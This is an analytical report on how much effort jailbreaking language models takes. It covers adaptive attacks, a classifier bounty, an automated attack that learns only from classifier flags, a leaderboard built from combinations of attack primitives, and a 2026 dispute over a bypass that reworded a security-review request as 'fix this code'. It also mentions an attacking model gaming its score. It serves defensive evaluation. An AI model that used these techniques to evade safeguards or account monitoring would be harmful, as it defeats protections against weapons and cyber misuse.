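### Hours, queries, dollars and accounts

Expert hours measure the effort of a skilled jailbreaker working by hand. They are a poor measure of a novice's effort, because novices usually copy a technique from someone else. They also apply only to the first person who finds the technique. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro records the attacker's time for each attack, and one attack took about 150 minutes. But a jailbreak shared on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on the new model unchanged, so anyone who had kept a copy needed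 almost no time.

The number of queries measures effort for an attacker who automates the attempts. A person typing by hand might manage a few hundred queries in a day, while a program can send hundreds of thousands. An attack that needs many queries is therefore impractical for a curious user, but the number is little obstacle to a programmer unless the developer limits how fast customers can send requests or notices the pattern.

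Measuring effort in dollars suits a threat model in which the attacker has a budget. Dollar figures allow comparisons between models with different prices, and policymakers can easily understand them. But researchers usually count only the cost of using the model, not the salaries of the people who designed the attack.

Developers can ban attackers whose accounts are flagged. Bans may be the tightest limit on an ordinary criminal, but testers seldom measure their effect because developers often exempt testers' accounts so that testing can continue.

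Units of effort aren't interchangeable. An attack may cost little money but use up a great many accounts, or it may take an expert a month to invent and a beginner a minute to use. The most informative unit measures the resource that the attacker in the threat model would run out of first.

### Testing with attacks that adapt

Making many attempts is of little use if none of them suits the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that most published defences had faced only fixed lists of old attack prompts or general-purpose attack software on a small budget. Real attackers see the defence first and then design the attack. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences, each with a method they thought likely to beat it. They used reinforcement learning (which trains an attacking model by rewarding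 its successes), an evolutionary search that keeps and varies the best prompts, and in one case a search guided by the target's internal calculations. They also ran a contest for human attackers.

The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that add clarifying instructions to the prompt had allowed as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks to succeed, and the search raised this to over 95%. Against a model trained to resist attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model specifically against jailbreaks, failed on every request in the test. Of four separate filters, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the best let through 71%.

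Keeping the details of the MELON defence secret gave some protection, but not much. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy request and checks whether the model behaves suspiciously. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without this information, and 95% of the time when the attacking software had a full description of the defence.

The study offers limited evidence about jailbreaks because it tested only two of its 12 defences against them and the other ten against prompt injection. Most were also single research defences rather than the layered systems that large developers run. The general lesson probably still applies to jailbreaks of layered systems, since McKenzie and colleagues saw the same jump in attack success, from 0% to 71%, when they adapted a jailbreak to one.

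Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked. They hold that a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. Cryptographers reason the same way, because a cipher has to withstand an attacker who has copied the message and can work on it in private. But an attacker targeting a commercial model has to keep sending requests to the company defending it, and the company may notice a day of intensive automated attack. So a developer needs a test without tight computing limits to find out whether a weakness exists, and then a measure of attacker effort to judge who could exploit it.

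Automated attackers also need supervision because they optimise a score and can sometimes raise it without achieving anything. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This earned a high score but revealed nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### The Constitutional Classifiers bounty

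Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers in 2024 and 2025 are the best-known attempt to buy a large amount of human effort. The first was a bug bounty in 2024, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical, which made the attackers' task harder than it would have been in normal use.

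Anthropic then opened a more usable version to the public for about a week in February 2025, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes this result as one fully successful attack in over 3,700 hours.

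The 3,700 hours are a total across everyone in the public challenge, so they don't measure the work needed to find a universal jailbreak. The average participant spent about 11 hours, many presumably tried the same ideas, and the winner had only a week. The total is better evidence that a casual user is unlikely to succeed, since several hundred motivated people mostly failed. It is weaker evidence about a gifted specialist who works on the problem for months, because nobody in either test did quite that.

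The two tests still set a useful precedent, because Anthropic reported how many people took part, for how long, and what they had to achieve. A statement that the system had "withstood red teaming" would have left out these details.

### How long a skilled team needs

AISI measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies described two models released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first took about ten minutes, because the team already knew a public attack that worked. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours, over 40 times as long.

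Jailbreak times vary as much within a single model as between models. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, which its developer had concentrated on, and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. A single time for a model is therefore almost meaningless unless the kind of harm is also reported. A system card can report strong safeguards on the same day that people post alarming screenshots because the two may concern different kinds of request.

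Davies attributes the improvement more to companies' deliberate investment in measures such as separate classifiers and extra training than to models becoming more capable. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models tended to be somewhat harder to break, but the relationship was weak. The summary of the talk gives an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness.

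Time is, as Davies says, "a pretty rough metric". How long an attack takes depends on who is attacking and what they already know. In the ten-minute result, if the team had not seen the public attack, the first model would have looked stronger and the improvement smaller. AISI's team also gets better with practice, so seven hours in late 2025 may represent more resistance than seven hours a year earlier. And timing ends at the first success, which can come early by luck. Times from the same team, on the same subject, a few months apart are probably comparable, but times from two different organisations are not.

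Seven hours is also short enough for a criminal group to spend in one working day, though it is a real obstacle to a casual attacker. Davies similarly expects dedicated adversaries to develop more sophisticated attacks as the defences improve.

### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

AISI itself provided an example of such an attack in February 2026. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) presents an automated method in which the attacker learns only whether the classifier flagged each query. Most earlier automated attacks needed more information, such as the classifier's numerical scores or a collection of jailbreaks that already worked.

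AISI tried the method on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and on the input classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-5. AISI scored answers to difficult biological questions by checking them for specific technical details. These questions were not used to develop the attack, so the results show that the attack generalised.

| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
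| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Approximate cost | $330 | $210 |
| Average score | 25.5% (68% with better prompting) | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% (80.4% with better prompting) | 94.3% |

Before the attack, the average score against Anthropic's system was zero. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, and that this was the first fully automated attack of its kind known to have worked against its system. The OpenAI result concerns one layer of OpenAI's defences. In both cases, AISI used a separate, simple jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals, which AISI says are much easier to overcome than the classifiers.

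The queries cost only $330, or about a twentieth of a cent each, but that figure understates the effort needed to break Anthropic's safeguards. The method took months of research to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. At any plausible salary, that labour cost far more than the queries. AISI has withheld some details and has not released the code, so other attackers would have to do much of this work again.

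The 660,000 queries are the larger obstacle for an attacker without special permission. AISI used accounts that the developers had agreed not to ban. A long series of blocked requests would probably get an ordinary account banned well before the attack was finished.

As a rough calculation, suppose that half of the 660,000 queries are blocked and that the developer closes an account after 100 blocks. The attack would use up 3,300 accounts. The criminals in the earlier invented threat model had 30 accounts and could replace them in two days, so they would need 110 sets of accounts and more than seven months, but their plan allowed only three months. An attacker with thousands of stolen API keys could finish much sooner, and a developer that waited for 10,000 blocks before closing an account would hardly slow anyone down.

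For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. Improving the classifier may not be enough, because the attack method finds weaknesses in general and attackers could use it again on the new version. However, batch-level monitoring would be difficult on a service that retains no customer data, and less effective against an attacker who practised first on a substitute system, as McKenzie and colleagues did.

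Both companies have since added measures against this attack.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Readers can't rank two models if one result is in hours and the other is in queries. FAR.AI tried to solve this in its July 2026 leaderboard by running the same attacks on every model and reporting the price of a successful attack.

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks, which they call primitives. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as a fictional document with a gap for the model to fill. Another 21 are additions that make the request more persuasive, 17 change the form of the text, for example by encoding it, and six are standard follow-up messages. Most came from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The researchers adapted these because developers tend to patch the exact wording of any prompt that circulates widely.

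The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies roughly evenly, so the red-teamer could not refine only one favourite.

Running every combination on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so the testing had three stages. Each combination was first tried on eight requests in each of FAR.AI's five domains. If it succeeded on at least four of the eight in a domain, it was tried on 24 new requests there and had to succeed on half. Combinations that passed both stages were tried on all 72 requests in the domain and had to reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

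The first stage loses few good attacks. A combination that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four requests out of eight, while one that works 10% of the time has about a 0.5% chance.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
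| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The average cost is the total spent attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The 63 jailbreaks found for Grok 4.5, at $58 each, work out to a total of roughly $3,650. This average is undefined for the two models with no jailbreaks, so the last two figures are statistical lower bounds.

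The raw counts understate the expert's contribution because the expert set was half the size of the random one. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already revealed. Across the two weak models and five domains, the success rates of the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search therefore seems to be a good guide to where a model is weak, but its success rates greatly understate how easily a skilled person could exploit the weakness.

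The researchers also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 more technical requests at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. An attacker using Grok could therefore get answers to a few of these requests just by repeating them.

Progress between versions was uneven. Ten of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model was about as vulnerable as the older one or more so.

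### Estimating the cost of one jailbreak

The simple average has two weaknesses as a measure of an attacker's costs. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and must be reasonably sure that it is reliable. The average also treats ten slight variations on one idea as ten separate discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore calculated a second estimate, which imagines an attacker who tests combinations in random order and stops at the first that proves universal:

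cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy factor

The attacker gives each combination a quick screen of eight attempts and continues only if at least four succeed. To confirm a promising one takes 103 attempts in total, which comes from a standard formula for sample sizes:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

With this many attempts, the attacker has only a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak whose true success rate is 75%, and an 80% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 85%. If a share s of the combinations pass the screen, the average number of attempts per combination is:

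8 + s × (103 − 8)

The number of combinations an attacker tries depends on how common the successful ones are. Each combination v gets a weight w(v), which is its probability of passing both the screen and the confirmation. Before calculating the probability of passing the confirmation, the researchers mark down combinations with middling success rates and treat those above 90% as fully reliable. If there are N combinations and their weights add up to W, the attacker will try N/W of them on average. For example, if ten of 1,000 combinations are certain to pass and the rest are certain to fail, the attacker will try 100 on average.

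Finally, the redundancy factor corrects for successful attacks that resemble each other. The researchers measure the overlap between two combinations, ρ(u,v), as the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, after leaving out any block common to the whole set. The factor is then:

redundancy factor = [sum over all pairs of w(u) × w(v) × ρ(u,v)] / [sum of w(v)²]

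The sum in the numerator includes each combination paired with itself, for which ρ is 1. If ten equally good jailbreaks have nothing in common, the factor is 10/10 = 1 and the estimate does not change. If each pair shares half its blocks, the factor is (10 + 90 × 0.5)/10 = 5.5. If all ten are identical, it is 10.

In a hypothetical example, each attempt on a model costs ten cents, 5% of 1,000 combinations pass the screen, and the weights add up to ten. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per combination and tries 100 combinations, which costs $127.50. If the successes overlap by half, the correction raises the estimate to about $701.

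This correction is debatable. An attacker who drew at random from those 1,000 combinations would spend $127.50 on average however similar the ten successes were, because any of them would do. The higher figure makes more sense as a measure of how exposed the model is, because an attacker with a slightly different set of building blocks might lack the one idea that works, and the developer might be able to block all ten jailbreaks with a single fix.

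By this method, a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs between $102 for chemical weapons and $206 for cyber. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. The choice of measure makes a large difference. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a simple average cost of $24 for cyber attacks on Grok 4.5, compared with $206 by the second method.

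### Where the $14,000 comes from

When no combination works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace W with −ln(0.05), or about 3, the bound for any test with no successes. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, the true share is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try at least about 334 on average. Multiplying this by the cost of testing each combination gives the lower bound, which they report as $14,200.

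The report does not give the price per attempt, so nobody can recalculate this figure from it. At the invented price of ten cents, an attacker who gave all 334 combinations the full 103 attempts would spend about $3,440, and one who dropped each combination after eight failed attempts would spend $267. On a model as well defended as Fable 5, almost every combination should fail the eight-attempt screen, so the second attacker's bound should be about a thirteenth of the first's. Yet the published bound is $14,200 for both. The bound for biology is also the same on all four models, although their prices differ.

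The bound therefore appears to be a common ceiling, set at roughly the cost of fully testing every combination. If so, an attacker who gave up quickly on failures could reach the same statistical limit for about $1,100. That would still be more than every estimate for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the order of the models stayed the same whenever the researchers varied their assumptions. But the headline claim of a more than hundredfold difference in cost depends on how they calculated the bound, and it compares that bound with averages calculated by a different method.

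The $14,200 is also an average, though the report describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If 0.3% of combinations were universal, about a quarter of attackers would find a universal one within the first 100 they tried.

### What the price leaves out

The leaderboard covers only static attacks, whose text is fixed before the attacker sees any response. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them for every combination and request would have been too expensive. They accept that these methods can be especially effective against the strongest models. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore reflect only static attacks, a weakness that Nasr and colleagues found in earlier research. Franco's tree search, which did adapt, got harmful answers from Fable 5 on about 5% of requests, though it found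 no single technique that worked across a domain.

The price also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. It covers use of the target model but excludes the work of collecting the building blocks, writing the code and choosing the expert combinations. It also ignores banned accounts. According to the announcement, the figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not a market price. They are best for comparing models, because the toolkit was the same each time.

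Errors in the automated judging could hide universal jailbreaks. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the judges had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes but had missed 23.6% of the real successes, including a third of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, and would usually fall short of the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses probably fall mostly on weaker answers, because the same system did identify ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the missed successes make it less reassuring that the random search found none for biology. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted, but argue that this does not affect the comparison between models.

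Developers have replaced most of the four models since July. For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attack of one or more messages gets past the safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates suggest that Google's safeguards are still weaker than OpenAI's, but nobody can convert them into FAR.AI's dollar figures, because getting past the safeguards once, on one request, is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

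### Experts, crowds and software

Nasr and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of human and automated attackers. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 prompt injection challenges, and together they beat all of them. The automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of these challenges.

The contest results look different when measured by effort. In one challenge, MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, and 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without the defence. Somebody always got through in the end, but the defence made success nearly 28 times rarer. Other results were less favourable to the defences. When a filter called PromptGuard protected Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so participants had perhaps learned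 from one version of the challenge and used their best prompts on the other. Success rates are hard to interpret because participants' skill changes during a contest.

Public contests attract a variety of attackers, including people whom companies would be unlikely to recruit as security testers. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer in Gray Swan's original public contest, which began in September 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. Participants in that contest broke some open models from Chinese companies within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever participants could usually break them within about a day.

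In Gray Swan's most recent contest, from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or one for every 36 messages. The rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke anything. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how well any one participant did, since a few skilled people probably account for many of the breaks and thousands of others for many of the failures. A developer estimating what a capable attacker could do would learn more from the top few participants' results.

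Gray Swan's largest contest by prize money began in October 2026, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It covered prompt injection through material such as web pages and forum posts, so its results will be of little use for understanding jailbreaks, though it does show where the companies think they need outside help.

Public contests have other limits. Gray Swan's public site offers only models with their safeguards in place. For some private tests, the company uses unprotected models and vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents now takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. So if nobody wins a contest, the models may have improved, or the best attackers may have stayed away.

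Attack software can run continuously at low cost, and developers can repeat the same attack after every change to a safeguard. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged that human attackers were still more successful than automated ones. Four months later, AISI's automated method broke a system that hundreds of people had fully broken only once in thousands of hours of attempts. The method still required experts, because a specialist team spent months writing it. But once such a tool exists, its owner can attack the next system for a few hundred dollars.

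A developer worried about casual users can learn a lot from a crowd of testers, or from a toolkit of public techniques like FAR.AI's. A developer worried about a criminal group or a state also needs specialists who know how the defence works, have time to build their own software, and count how many requests were blocked and how many accounts a real attacker would have lost. The number of people who could do this may grow. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become a competent red-teamer without years of experience.

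## The dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to restrict its newest models, the first time it had used such controls on an AI model. It acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak that consisted largely of rewording a request. The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, in large part because they had different ideas of what Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to protect.

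### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with extra safeguards, and only those safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected.

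Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass that week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models. A source in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said instead that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning.

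By Friday morning, Bessent and other senior officials were meeting about the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with officials and argued that a specific bypass was much less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards.

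At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

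### What Amazon's researchers showed

Amazon's report does not appear to be public. Outsiders know its contents mainly from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. According to her account, Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked the models to fix it instead. The researchers then manually turned the output into scripts that tested the patches, in several steps.

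A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) explains that an attacker could therefore use the same process to look for weaknesses. A script that tests a patch can also resemble an attack, because a direct way to check the repair is to try to trigger the flaw. This may be why Moussouris describes test scripts, while Anthropic says that in one case Fable produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

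Anthropic's first public response, the *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, described a demonstration that had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June.

### The government's case

The administration published no technical assessment, so its case is known only from a few public statements and many anonymous briefings. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public account on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. According to him, officials asked Amodei to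 fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass allowing someone to operate a cyberweapon had to be considered serious.

This argument has some merit. Officials had known about the bypass for less than a day and probably could not tell how far it extended. If one team had got past the safeguards within days of the launch, another might get further. A short pause would inconvenience customers, while a few more days of public access might let criminals or foreign states use abilities that Anthropic itself considered exceptional. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

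Officials also had worries that predated the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak.

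In the directive, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A story was also circulating that Mythos had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours during a red-team exercise. *The Once and Future Fable* traces the story to an Economist report of a senator's account of what the NSA's director had said. The story is too indirect to be much evidence of the model's abilities, but it may help explain the alarm.

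The two sides gave conflicting accounts of the calls. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness", and another source said the company had brushed off the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained only a demand to withdraw Fable, and that the company never refused to fix anything. A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

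Officials also gave inconsistent conditions for lifting the controls, one of which Anthropic could not meet by improving its classifier. Sacks wanted the controls to end once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. But an official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

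### Anthropic's reply and its comparison tests

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that new releases would halt if every company had to recall models for this reason. The US government, AISI and private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards for a total of thousands of hours before release, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

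The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that, according to Fable's own model card, AISI developed a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours. AISI extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acted as an agent. CNAS does not say how many kinds of request the jailbreak worked on.

Anthropic's strongest evidence came from giving the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. It found that "many less capable models", including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is the smallest Claude model and US export controls do not cover Kimi, so withdrawing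 Fable did not keep this particular exploit from anyone.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and did not report how many attempts each model needed or how much human help it had, so Fable may have been faster or more reliable. Still, the results make it unlikely that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker anything new.

### The security experts' appeal

Moussouris went further and denied that the technique was a bypass. Defenders constantly find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she considers helping with this an AI model's most valuable use in defence. She predicted that blocking the behaviour would only make the model worse for defenders. She also recalled an earlier mistake with export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on such controls, restricted "intrusion software" so broadly that the rules covered disclosing vulnerabilities and responding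 to attacks. She then spent years helping to negotiate exemptions.

On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking for an end to the controls. About 100 security professionals had signed by the next day, including people at Nvidia, Google and Adobe. The signatories agreed that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but said they were "not uniquely good", and that losing them would hurt defenders while adversaries' models kept improving.

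The signatories were well placed to judge what defenders need and what other models can do. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so the others could not assess the technique itself. Their claim about Mythos also seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The claim is easier to defend if it refers only to the abilities Fable displayed in Amazon's tests.

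Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They requested the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision. They also asked whether other public models had similar abilities, whether the department had tested all of them to the same standard, what would have to change for access to return, and who would decide.

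### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington for talks by 14 June, but the talks had stalled by the 16th. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He cited "significant progress" in daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The Commerce Department had assessed "diversion risks", the chance of the model reaching the wrong users, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable even to the approved organisations.

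The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable on 1 July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic promised in return to actively look for and address security risks, report malicious use to the government, and contribute to standards for later models.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, so nobody outside the company can weigh them against the benefit. Moussouris was wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block the technique, but her warning about defenders was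 at least partly right. In July she was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

The 99% figure applies to one known technique. It does not measure how the classifier performs against further rewording of the request, which an attacker would presumably try after being blocked.

Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its approval of the old safeguards is in tension with the decision to impose controls. But the assessment comes from Anthropic's summary, which includes no hours of testing, success rates or list of attacks. Safeguards that are strong overall can also have a weak spot, and the summary does not include CAISI's view of the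 one Amazon found.

### CNAS's proposals

CNAS published its analysis on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. CNAS considered the severity of the jailbreak unresolved, blamed the lack of an established process for judging such cases, and made four proposals.

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to meet AI companies every month to review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. It also wants the two agencies to run a standing process for new jailbreaks, in which they reproduce each attack, try variants of it and test it on models from different companies. They would then coordinate what the government shares internally and what it discloses to the public.

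They would assess how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it works only in single exchanges or also in long agentic tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is compared with what is already available, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique. Finally, the response should match the risk. It could range from patching the jailbreak to verifying users' identities or cutting off public access. The government could also help likely targets secure their systems.

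If this process had existed in June, testing variants and other companies' models would have directly addressed the main disagreement. But giving the NSA a central role may be a problem because, despite its relevant expertise, it had reportedly been lobbying for controls on Anthropic's models before anyone reported the jailbreak. Companies might reasonably want an agency that isn't arguing for restrictions to assess severity.

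### What were the safeguards protecting?

The participants used at least three threat models, each with a different asset to protect, and evidence that would settle the dispute under one model would not settle it under the others.

If the asset is the blocked behaviour itself, any blocked task the model performs is a failure, and Amazon's finding was a jailbreak. Fable refused to look for security flaws, then revealed them when the researchers reworded the request. This fits Xu and colleagues' definition, which compares the answer with the original request. One reproducible transcript would be enough to prove a jailbreak by this standard, and Anthropic in effect conceded the point when it wrote of a "reported bypass" and retrained the classifier. But Anthropic placed this behaviour in its safety margin of probably harmless requests, so a failure there shows that the boundary can be crossed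 without showing that anything dangerous got through.

If the asset is Mythos's exceptional hacking ability, the question is how much of it the technique unlocked. Anthropic's comparison tests are good evidence about the answers Amazon obtained, but they can't show what the technique would do on a harder task. A suitable test would use flaws that Mythos can find and other public models mostly cannot, and calculate:

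share unlocked = (jailbroken Fable − best public model) / (Mythos − best public model)

Suppose a test set contains 100 difficult flaws. The best public model finds 20 of them, and Mythos finds 60. If Fable finds 24 when asked to fix the code, the technique has unlocked 4/40, or 10%, of Mythos's advantage. If Fable finds 52, it has unlocked 80%, and the government's alarm would look justified. Every model Anthropic tried on Amazon's exploit task succeeded, and Mythos presumably would too. The formula then gives 0/0, because the task was too easy to measure the difference between the models.

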